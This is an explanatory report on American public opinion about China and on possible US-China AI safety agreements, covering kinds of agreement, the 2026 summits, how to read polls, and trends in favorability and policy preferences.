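# American public opinion on China and on AI agreements with Beijing

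## What the polls ask and what there is to agree on with Beijing

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 their governments resumed official talks about its dangers. Any agreement would have to survive politically in the United States, where most people view China unfavorably, though fewer do than in 2023. Polls about AI itself seem more favorable to an agreement. Majorities would put safety ahead of speed and favor some international limits on the technology, and supporters of a deal with Beijing cite these results as evidence that the public would back one.

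The two findings look hard to reconcile, because people who dislike a foreign government and expect it to cheat have an obvious reason not to sign anything with it. Perhaps those who dislike China and those who want an agreement are mostly different people. Perhaps they are the same people and see no conflict, because they have a modest agreement in mind or because they want a deal precisely with the country that worries them. Many answers about AI agreements may also be too lightly held to tell us much. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the two countries could agree on and how much a poll result can show.

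### Four kinds of agreement

The phrase "AI safety agreement" can cover any commitment between governments to reduce dangers from AI, which makes it a very loose thing to ask people about. The main types, in rising order of what they demand, are these:

| Type | What each government commits to | What the other side would need to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact channel | Meeting regularly and warning the other of serious incidents | Little, though a government could keep an incident quiet |
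| Shared guardrails | Similar tests and safeguards for advanced models, which each government applies at home | Whether developers run the tests and act on the results |
| Ban on one use | Keeping AI out of a named role, such as deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Software and procedures inside the other side's military |
| Verified limit or pause | Holding the most advanced AI development below a ceiling, or stopping it for a time | Data centers, chips and the computing that runs on them |

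Most of the detailed proposals from specialists are near the top of the table. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that borrows from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries hold regular talks about safety at sea. They read the precedents as showing that such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

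Shared guardrails would go further into how companies build and release AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, wants the two countries to begin with testing. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that they compare how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release. They would withhold other information, including specialist knowledge in fields like biology and the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model. Singer also opposes "chips for safety", in which Washington would loosen its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Some Chinese specialists are about as cautious. According to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, one Tsinghua University scholar calls a sweeping framework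 unrealistic and prefers exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a common vocabulary.

There is already a precedent for banning a single use of AI. In Lima in late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached. It required little, at least of Washington, which had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022.

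Under a verified limit or pause, each side would give up faster progress on its best models and would need a way to check that the other was doing the same. That would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment at data centers, which would mean access that neither government now gives the other.

The table lists agreements from less to more demanding, but the more demanding ones don't always require more trust. A contact channel requires very little. A verified limit requires a lot of inspection, so that neither party has to take the other's word. The types in between may depend on trust the most, because a government can promise to test its models, or to keep a human in charge of a weapon, without the other being able to check. A poll respondent who thinks Beijing would cheat could therefore reasonably prefer a strict agreement with inspectors to a loose one without them, and a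 question that asks only about an "agreement" would not show that preference.

### The 2026 summits

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 but made little progress. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society reports that the talks lapsed when the American administration changed.

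By the spring of 2026, interest in talking to Beijing about AI had revived, some of it outside government. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Beall heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. President Donald Trump then met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the talks had touched on "guardrails" and that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (SpaceWar). The visit led to no signed text (TNW), but it did produce a decision to open an official dialogue on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called that decision significant after more than two years without such a dialogue.

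Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. On the second day Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both agreements appear in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and in the White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) summarized in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

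EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would be worth reporting, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack, a mistake such a channel is meant to prevent.

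The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech in New York that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military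 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks.

At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also said the United States opposed worldwide regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day they met (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

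A reasonable test of what the two countries have agreed on is whether both governments have said so. The September dialogue and incident channel pass this test, but the November items so far do not. The official Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), mentions neither "minimum guardrails" nor an understanding on military AI. According to the report, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a Chinese proposal about AI in general, not a joint commitment about weapons.

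The silence in Beijing's statement on the meeting is weak evidence against the American claims, since the statement also left out the trade truce, which does exist. The American claims may be accurate. But only one side has described the conversation, and neither has explained its terms (a point Udinmwen (2026) makes about the military understanding in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so voters have very little to approve or reject. In the table's terms, the two countries have agreed on a contact channel, and American officials say they have the beginnings of shared guardrails and of a limit on military use. Nothing the governments have published comes near a verified limit on advanced AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

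Edelman, a participant in the long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, told Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue is based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Only surveys can show whether ordinary Americans see it the same way.

### How to read a poll

A typical national poll interviews a thousand or so people to estimate the views of some 260 million adults. Its accuracy depends a good deal on how the pollster recruits respondents. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling. The Pew Research Center, for instance, fills its American Trends Panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, so nearly every household has some chance of being invited. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of volunteers. The pollster then weights their answers, counting some people more heavily than others until the sample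 matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote.

Weighting works well when those characteristics capture what makes volunteers unusual. It may work less well for polls on AI, because people who answer online surveys for small rewards may know the technology better than their neighbors of the same age and schooling. Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through without reading. In 2022 Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of the adults under 30 said yes. Careless answers matter most when a poll reports that a small minority holds a surprising view, and less when it reports that two-thirds of the country agrees on something.

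Polls also differ in whom they describe. Some cover all adults in the country. Others cover only registered voters, which leaves out roughly a quarter of adult citizens, or only likely voters, a still narrower group identified by asking about past voting and present intentions. A senator deciding on a treaty may care mainly about likely voters. It is a common mistake to compare a poll of likely voters with an earlier poll of adults and call the difference a trend.

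The margin of error measures how far a result might be off purely because chance brought in these respondents and not others. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people interviewed. Suppose 55 percent of 1,000 respondents favor an agreement. Then 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000 is 0.0002475, its square root is about 0.0157, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 points. The true figure plausibly lies between 52 and 58 percent, so a majority is a safe reading. Now suppose the same 55 percent comes from the 300 Republicans in the sample. The margin grows to 5.6 points, the range runs from 49 to 61, and "most Republicans favor an agreement" is no longer safe. Weighting widens these margins somewhat. For an opt-in panel, which involves no random draw, the published margin is only as good as the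 assumption that the weights have fixed the sample. And no margin of error covers a badly written question.

"Not sure" answers deserve more attention than they usually get. If 45 percent support a proposal, 25 percent oppose it and 30 percent are not sure, a supporter can truthfully report a 20-point lead, or 64 percent support among those with an opinion, while an opponent can say that the proposal lacks a majority. A poll without a "not sure" option pushes those 30 percent to pick a side, and nobody can tell afterwards which respondents were unsure.

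Some pollsters use a forced choice, which makes respondents pick one of two opposed statements, for example that the United States should develop AI carefully even if China gets ahead, or that it should stay ahead of China even at some risk. This format has an advantage over asking whether people agree with a single statement, because many people will agree with almost anything that sounds sensible. But it assumes that a country must choose between safety and the lead. An agreement under which both countries slow down is meant to avoid that choice, so the answers cannot show directly whether people would support one.

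A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or by what precedes it. In a well-known example from 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to come to the United States and send home the news as they saw it. When that question came first, 36 percent said yes. When it followed a question about whether Russia should let American reporters do the same, 73 percent did. The earlier question introduced the idea that rules should apply to both sides. A question about AI limits can include or omit the same idea by including or omitting a phrase like "if China does too".

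This is why it matters who wrote the questionnaire. An advocacy poll is one that a group campaigning on the issue has paid for or run. The interviewing may be competent and the numbers are usually genuine, but the group chooses the wording and order of the questions and decides which results to publish. Public consultation surveys influence respondents more openly, by giving them a briefing and arguments for and against before asking for a decision. These surveys estimate what people might think after a short, balanced debate, which can be quite different from what they ordinarily think.

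Many respondents have no opinion on an unfamiliar subject, but some will give one if asked. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about repealing the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist. About a third took a position. These people were probably not lying. An interviewer had politely asked a question that sounded as if it had an answer, and they worked one out from whatever came to mind, such as how they felt about government or what the word "public" suggested.

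The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer most survey questions from whichever considerations are on their minds at the time, drawn from a mixture that is often contradictory. On abortion or taxes the mixture is fairly settled, so the answers are too. Very few Americans have ever thought about a verified ceiling on AI development. Asked about one, a person may answer from a fear of runaway machines or a dislike of the Chinese government, or may simply like the sound of "safety". Each of those attitudes can be sincere and stable, but the answer can still change when the next question or news story brings a different one to mind.

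## How Americans rate China in the long-running surveys

Nearly all Americans have an opinion on China, while fewer have one on limits on AI. In the Pew Research Center's latest figures, from March 2026, 71 percent of adults had an unfavorable opinion of the country, 27 percent had a favorable one, and only 2 percent did not answer (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). Pollsters have asked this question in much the same words for decades, so we can track how the answers have changed and check one organization's results against another's.

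American opinion of China hit a record low in 2023, when 14 percent of Americans viewed the country favorably in Pew's survey and 15 percent did in the one by the polling company Gallup. Both figures have roughly doubled since then.

### The two main series

Pew Research Center asks people whether their opinion of China is very favorable, somewhat favorable, somewhat unfavorable or very unfavorable, and its *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists every result since 2005. Pew interviewed people by telephone until 2020, when it moved the question to its American Trends Panel, whose members mostly answer online. The March 2026 survey had 3,507 respondents and a margin of error of 1.9 points, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026). Of the panel members Pew invited, 87 percent took part. The response rate is only 3 percent after counting the many people who had earlier refused to join the panel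 or had dropped out of it, so even a probability panel like this one needs weighting.

Gallup telephones a random sample every February. Interviewers read a list of countries in random order and ask whether the person's overall opinion of each is very favorable, mostly favorable, mostly unfavorable or very unfavorable (Gallup, 2025). The February 2026 survey reached 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of four percentage points, according to Axios' *More Americans hold dim view of allies Trump antagonizes* (2026). In that survey, 34 percent viewed China favorably and 61 percent unfavorably.

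The table shows both organizations' results in percent, starting from Gallup's most recent high point. The last two columns come from questions about whether China is an enemy.

| Year | Favorable, Gallup | Favorable, Pew | Name China as greatest enemy, Gallup | Call China an enemy, Pew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 53 | 38 (phone) | 11 | |
| 2019 | 41 | 26 (phone) | 21 | |
| 2020 | 33 | 27 (phone), 19 (online) | 22 | 26 (phone) |
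| 2021 | 20 | 21 | 45 | 34 |
| 2022 | 20 | 16 | 49 | 35 (January), 25 (spring) |
| 2023 | 15 | 14 | 50 | 38 |
| 2024 | 20 | 16 | 41 | 42 |
| 2025 | 29 | 21 | | 33 |
| 2026 | 34 | 27 | | 28 |

### Why Gallup's figure is higher than Pew's

In 2026 the two organizations' favorable ratings were seven points apart. Sampling error is the obvious suspect. When two samples are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

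√(1.9² + 4²) = √19.61 ≈ 4.4 points

If both surveys measured the same thing, chance would put their results more than 4.4 points apart about one time in twenty, and seven or more points apart about one time in five hundred. Only about 775 of Gallup's respondents rated each country in 2025, but the margin of error for that group still rounds to four points. So something other than chance probably accounts for most of the gap.

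One possible explanation for the 2026 gap is the mode of interview, because people may be more reluctant to sound hostile to a live interviewer than to a screen. Pew tested this in the spring of 2020 by asking the question both ways, and 27 percent viewed China favorably by telephone but only 19 percent did online. That eight-point difference would be enough to explain the whole gap.

But survey mode can't explain the whole gap. In 2019 both organizations still polled by phone, and Gallup's figure was 15 points higher than Pew's. In 2021 and 2023, when Pew polled online and Gallup by phone, their figures were within a point of each other. Some of the earlier gap comes from the share of people who gave no opinion, which in 2018 was 14 percent in Pew's survey and 2 percent in Gallup's. Among people who did give an opinion that year, 54 percent were still favorable in Gallup's survey, against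 44 percent in Pew's. The wording may also matter, since "mostly favorable" and "somewhat favorable" could appeal to different people with mixed feelings. Gallup also asks about China alongside some twenty other countries, including Iran and North Korea, which may make China look better by comparison.

The surveys were also taken at different times, with Gallup finishing its interviews on February 16 and Pew starting on March 23. In between, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war raised tensions between Washington and Beijing, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). That could have lowered China's rating in Pew's survey by a point or two. But the gap was eight points in 2025, before the war, so the dates are unlikely to explain much of it.

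The cause of the gap therefore remains partly unknown, and neither 27 nor 34 percent can be taken as the exact share of Americans who like China. The two organizations agree much more closely on the change between 2025 and 2026, when Pew's favorable figure rose six points and Gallup's rose five. Gallup's five-point rise could be chance if taken alone, since the margin of error on the difference between two of its surveys is almost six points, but its 19-point rise since 2023 could not. It is safest to compare each series only with itself. Comparing Pew's 2025 figure with Gallup's 2026 figure would show a 13-point jump that neither organization found.

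### How opinion fell

Gallup first asked about China in September 1979, the year the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations, and found that 64 percent of Americans viewed it favorably. That share reached a record high of 72 percent in early 1989. It had fallen to 34 percent by August, two months after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. For the next thirty years it stayed between 33 and 53 percent.

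The 2026 favorable rating of 34 percent is far above the 2023 low, but it only matches the figure just after Tiananmen and is close to the lowest that Gallup recorded between then and the pandemic. The unfavorable share, at 61 percent, is still slightly larger than in any Gallup survey before 2020.

In Pew's telephone surveys, the share of Americans with a favorable view of China fell from 52 percent in 2011 to 36 percent in 2013, then partly recovered to 43 percent by 2017. Favorable ratings then fell steeply, from 53 percent in 2018 to 15 percent in 2023 in Gallup's series.

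The usual explanations for the fall are the trade war that began in 2018 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the timing of Gallup's polls lets us roughly divide the fall between them. Gallup polled in early February 2020, when the outbreak in Wuhan was in the news but had not yet disrupted life in the United States. China's rating had already dropped to 33 percent, so it lost 20 of the 38 points before the pandemic reached most Americans. It lost another 13 over the following year and the last 5 by 2023.

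The first 20 points were lost during the trade war, but that timing doesn't show that trade caused the loss. In the spring of 2019, Pew found that half of Americans thought China's growing economy was good for the United States, while 41 percent thought it was bad. They were much more worried about China's growing military power, which 81 percent called bad, according to Samoa Observer's *Pew survey*, a news report on the results. The tariff dispute may have drawn attention to a country that people already worried about for other reasons.

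Pew's question about how much confidence people have in Xi Jinping to "do the right thing regarding world affairs" helps to separate the stages. In the telephone surveys, 39 percent had confidence in him in 2018 and 38 percent in 2019, while China's favorable rating fell by 12 points. By the spring of 2020, confidence in Xi had fallen to 22 percent, while China's favorable rating had barely changed. This is consistent with people holding the trade dispute against the country and then blaming its leader for the outbreak, but two questions from one pollster are weak evidence for that explanation.

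*Growing American Concern About The Middle Kingdom (2021)*, from the polling newsletter of the Republican strategist Karl Rove, noted that the share naming China as the greatest enemy had doubled in a year. The newsletter linked the increase partly to the pandemic and partly to months of campaign messages in 2020 from Trump and Senate candidates about the threat from China. Because the pandemic and the campaign overlapped, an annual survey can't separate their effects.

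In Pew's surveys, 16 percent of Americans viewed China favorably in 2022, 14 percent in 2023 and 16 percent in 2024, which suggests that opinion was low for several years rather than briefly reacting to one week of news. The low point may still partly reflect the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, while Gallup was interviewing, before an American fighter jet shot it down.

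### Competitor or enemy

Pew asks Americans whether, on balance, they think of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. In a survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026, 60 percent said competitor, 28 percent enemy and 10 percent partner. The share who said enemy was 42 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025.

This measure varies more than the favorability rating. The share calling China an enemy fell from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring, and a year later it was 38 percent. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two surveys, which may have raised the standard for calling a country an enemy. Americans had not grown fonder of China. That spring, 82 percent had an unfavorable opinion of it, so most of the people who disliked China must have chosen some other label.

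The trend looks less encouraging under a different set of labels. In February, AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked people how they would describe various countries' relationships with the United States. For China, 5 percent chose "close allies", 18 percent "friendly but not close allies", 44 percent "not friendly but not enemies" and 31 percent "enemies". For Russia, 41 percent chose "enemies", and for North Korea, 54 percent did.

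AP-NORC's figure had hardly changed since March 2025, when 33 percent called China and the United States enemies. Only half of the 2026 sample, 544 people, answered the question, so the margin of error is nearly six points. The survey could easily have missed a fall as large as the one Pew found, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Pew's trend.

Gallup asks people to name the country they consider America's greatest enemy, without offering them a list. Half named China in 2023, and 41 percent did in February 2024, the latest reading in Gallup's published trend. Gallup's *Americans Still See China as Nation's Top Foe, Russia Second* (2024) reports that 67 percent of Republicans named China, compared with 40 percent of independents and 18 percent of Democrats, who named Russia more often.

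Because each person can name only one country, China's share depends on what other countries are doing. In 2018, when North Korea's missiles were in the news, 51 percent named North Korea and only 11 percent named China. The drop in 2024 came as mentions of Iran rose from 2 to 9 percent, after months of news about its support for the Houthis, Yemeni rebels who were attacking ships. Some people who stopped naming China may have thought no better of it than before. Pew asks a similar open question about the greatest threat to the country, and the share naming China fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025).

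### Who has warmed

Both parties have warmed to China since 2023, but at different times and by different amounts. In Pew's surveys, which count people who lean toward a party as members of it, the favorable share has moved like this:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 18% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| Republicans | 10% | 9% | 16% | 18% |

Republicans warmed toward China mostly between 2024 and 2025, when the share calling it an enemy fell from 59 to 45 percent. That share has held steady since. Democrats warmed more the following year, rising eight points to the Republicans' two. Because Democrats made up 48 percent of the 2026 sample, their rise added almost four points to the national figure, while the Republicans' rise added less than one. Democrats account for about two-thirds of the national improvement since 2023.

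Gallup, which counts independents separately, also finds that Republicans' views of China have stopped improving. *Gallup's Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows (2026)* reports that 42 percent of Democrats, 38 percent of independents and 18 percent of Republicans view China favorably. The Republican figure rose from 6 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025 and then fell, though a five-point change in such a small group of respondents could be chance.

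A third series also shows that both parties have warmed toward China overall. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports results from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a country from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). China's average rating rose from 26 in August 2024, its lowest in the Council's surveys, to 39 in July 2026. It rose from 29 to 45 among Democrats and from 20 to 31 among Republicans.

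Age divides Americans almost as much as party does. According to Silver and Clancy, 34 percent of adults under 50 view China favorably, compared with 19 percent of those 50 and older. The age gap is especially large among Republicans. In that party, 32 percent of those under 50 call China an enemy, compared with 55 percent of those 50 and older. Among Democrats, the figures are 10 and 18 percent. A typical younger Republican, like most Democrats of any age, thinks of China as a competitor.

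### Why opinion has improved

Many people attribute the change to Trump. They argue that his tariffs and quarrels with allies have made China look better by comparison, especially to Democrats. The timing of the rise among Democrats fits this explanation, and so does the partisan split over the United States' position in the world. *Gallup's Americans' Views on the Nation's Global Image and Power (2026)* found that 7 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans were satisfied with that position, a record gap of 73 points, up from 51 a year earlier.

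However, the improvement started before Trump returned to office. The share of Americans with a favorable view of China in Gallup's survey rose from 15 to 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was president, almost entirely because the share among independents rose from 18 to 29 percent. A reaction against Trump also can't easily explain why Republicans warmed. They may have been following him instead, since he has sought better relations with Xi, but the surveys of early 2026 don't show the further warming that this would predict after the two leaders' trade truce of late 2025. Republicans gave China a higher score in the Chicago Council's July survey, taken after the May summit in Beijing, than in 2024, but without a 2025 reading we can't tell when the rise happened.

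*China hawks are losing the public opinion battle*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, objects on different grounds. It argues that a backlash against Trump can't be the main cause, because Democrats support better ties with China even though Trump is pursuing them. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a less military foreign policy. The argument seems hasty, since Democrats could think better of China because they dislike what Trump is doing to Canada or Ukraine, even if they pay no attention to his China policy.

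The article puts more weight on generational change, but nearly all of the 13-point rise in Pew's favorable figure since 2023 must come from people changing their minds. Adults under 50 are 15 points more favorable toward China than those over 50, but only about 5 percent of today's adults have turned 18 since 2023. If these new adults view China as other people under 50 do, and they replaced people with the views of the over-50s, they raised the favorable figure by 5 percent of 15 points, which is less than one point.

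The evidence for tariffs as a separate cause is weak. Pew's favorable figure rose by five points in its survey of late March 2025. *Pew Research Center's Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans (2025)* notes that the survey came after Trump's new tariffs on China in February and early March but before the sweeping ones in April. Americans in that survey doubted that higher tariffs on Chinese goods would help the country or themselves, but 46 percent thought China gained more from the trade relationship, while 10 percent thought the United States did. People can evidently be skeptical of tariffs without having a good opinion of China. China's rating also fell during the first trade war and has risen during the second, so tariffs by themselves don't push opinion in a consistent direction.

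Fading memories of the pandemic would explain why views of China began to recover in both parties at about the same time. Gallup's figure has returned to its February 2020 level, as one would expect if anger over the virus had worn off and the older grievances had remained. In Pew's online surveys, Republicans are at 18 percent, close to their March 2020 level of 15, but Democrats are at 34 percent, well above their March 2020 level of 22. Fading anger over the pandemic could account for most of the Republican recovery, but Democrats seem to have had some further reason to warm. This is an inference from dates, since none of these surveys asked people whether they still held the pandemic against China.

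Chinese apps and culture are the explanation with the least data behind it. Yeung, reporting on Pew's results for CNN, linked them to growing curiosity about Chinese culture and entertainment on Western social media. Younger people use those platforms more and like China better, but they already liked it better in 2019, when 49 percent of adults under 30 had an unfavorable view, compared with 67 percent of those 50 and older. People who like China may also seek out Chinese videos. To settle the question, a pollster would have to track what the same people watch and what they think of China over time.

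The best-supported explanation is probably that hostility from the pandemic years has faded in both parties, and that Democrats have warmed further to China since Trump's return. If so, some of the Democratic gain may disappear under another president.

### What a favorability rating measures

The question doesn't specify what "China" means. One respondent may be thinking of the Communist Party, another of a factory that closed or a trip to Shanghai. In an interview published by the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR), a speaker discussing an earlier Pew survey reported that about half of Americans saw tensions over Taiwan as a very serious problem for the United States, and about half saw China's human rights policies that way. Slightly fewer were as concerned about China's growing technological power. Any of these worries can lead to an unfavorable answer, but only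 the one about technology has much to do with AI.

Ratings also respond quickly to quarrels between governments. In early February 2003, 59 percent of Americans viewed France favorably. By mid-March, with France opposing the invasion of Iraq, only 34 percent did. Americans were presumably reacting to the dispute, since they can't have learned much about the French in those six weeks. Gallup's later surveys show France back above 70 percent within eight years. A low rating of China might make an agreement with Beijing harder to sign, but an agreement that seemed to be working could also raise the rating.

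The full answers show more about how strongly people feel than the headline figure does. The share of Americans with a "very unfavorable" opinion of China fell from 44 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2026. The largest group, at 41 percent, now has a "somewhat unfavorable" opinion.

The rating also doesn't measure trust. Of the questions in these series, the one about confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs comes closest. Confidence in him has risen from 8 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2026, while 71 percent have little or none and 11 percent have never heard of him. Pew added the "never heard of" option in 2023, which partly explains the drop from 16 percent in 2022. But the question doesn't measure whether Americans think China would keep an agreement, since someone can doubt that Xi will do the right thing and still expect him to honor a deal that serves Chinese interests.

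## What Americans want done about China

Americans who dislike the Chinese government may want Washington to confront it, avoid it or make deals with it. Researchers can distinguish these views with surveys about policy, but not with favorability ratings. In 2026, most Americans believed that China wants to dominate the world, but most also favored a trade deal with it, as long as the United States kept its most sensitive technology to itself.

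### The Brookings and Chicago Council survey

*Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these surveys. The Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published it in December 2026. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,022 adults from its KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, in English and Spanish between September 25 and October 5. The margin of error is 3.1 points. The interviews began on the last day of Xi's visit to Washington, so people answered just as the two governments were announcing their AI dialogue.

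Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026) examines whether the public has shared Washington's focus on competition over the past decade. The public largely has in its views of China's intentions and abilities. Americans believe that China wants to replace the United States as the world's dominant power, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026). They also credit China's political and economic system with promoting innovation and growth. Asked what gives China its global influence, 88 percent named technology and innovation, 86 percent economic strength and 84 percent military strength, which are too close to rank, while only 58 percent named culture.

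Few people seem to conclude from this that the United States should prepare to fight. Respondents across the political spectrum called avoiding a military conflict a very important goal. The Brookings analysts infer from the results that the public may also be open to a stable and predictable relationship with China, though respondents did not say so themselves.

The survey also asked about China's government and its people separately, which the usual favorability question doesn't do. Supporters of both parties disliked the Chinese Communist Party and government but liked the Chinese people. Goodwill toward the people does little to help an AI agreement, because the agreement would be with the government.

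The parties disagree more about how strong China should be allowed to become. Democrats see China as a technologically advanced equal. They strongly dislike its government but want to cooperate with it where possible, and most call cooperation on shared challenges, such as climate change and arms control, a very important goal. They are divided on whether they would be comfortable with China being a global power alongside the United States. Republicans think China is strong in manufacturing but behind the United States overall, and they want it to stay behind.

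If an AI agreement set limits that let China catch up, it would create the equality that makes Republicans uncomfortable. They might prefer limits that kept the American lead at its current size, but Beijing would have less reason to accept them.

### Suspicion and a trade deal

In a poll for NPR and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, published shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, 78 percent of Americans said China wants to play a dominant role in the world, while 11 percent said it wants to share leadership (*Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 2026). Republicans were the most likely to say it wants a dominant role, at 89 percent, but about three-quarters of Democrats and independents agreed. Ipsos asked 1,025 adults the questions about China in mid-March.

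Fifty-six percent of Americans said China's growing economic power was a greater threat to the United States than its growing military power, while 29 percent said the reverse and 13 percent said China was no threat. Majorities in every party chose the economy, though 36 percent of Republicans chose the military, compared with 24 percent of Democrats. In 2019, far more people told Pew that China's military growth was bad for the United States than said so of its economic growth. Opinion may have shifted less than this suggests, because Pew asked about each separately and this poll made people choose. Some of the 56 percent may be just as worried about China's military as they were in 2019.

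The economic worry hasn't made people want less trade. Two-thirds said tariffs on Chinese goods had been bad for the American economy, and 76 percent said they had been bad for the cost of living. Seventy-two percent favored a deal in which the United States would lower its tariffs and China would buy more American farm products. Support was 77 percent among Democrats, 74 percent among independents and 70 percent among Republicans.

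So are the people who suspect China and the people who want a deal the same people? Mostly they must be. If 78 percent of a sample hold one view and 72 percent hold another, the share holding both is at least

78 + 72 − 100 = 50 percent

If Ipsos asked everyone both questions, then at least half of the respondents believed that China wants to dominate the world and still favored a trade deal with it. Among Republicans, at least 59 percent did.

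However, 74 percent of Republicans in this poll also favored raising tariffs on Chinese goods, so by the same arithmetic at least 44 percent of Republicans favored both raising tariffs and a deal to lower them. Some may see high tariffs as a way to get a better deal, but others probably just approved of each proposal as they heard it, which is a reason to read these results with caution.

Many respondents had little information on which to base their answers. Montanaro (2026) reports in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* that only 42 percent were following news about relations with China at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy.

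### Closer or more distant

For *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,068 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on May 18–22, just after the Beijing summit. Thirty-five percent said the United States should seek a closer relationship with China, 15 percent said a more distant one, 22 percent said no change, and 29 percent were not sure. YouGov reports that 33 percent had wanted more distance three years earlier.

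Answers to another question shifted by about as much. It asked whether it was more important to keep good relations with China or to stand firm to stop it from seizing Taiwan. In 2023, standing firm led by 51 percent to 24. In 2026, good relations led by 36 percent to 34, a difference that isn't statistically meaningful. Drops of 17 or 18 points are far too large to be due to chance in samples of about this size. But because the question is about Taiwan, the shift shows less willingness to risk a war over the island, which isn't quite the same as a softer line on China in general. The Chicago Council found a similar decline in support for using American troops if China invaded Taiwan, from 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in July 2026, as Kafura reports.

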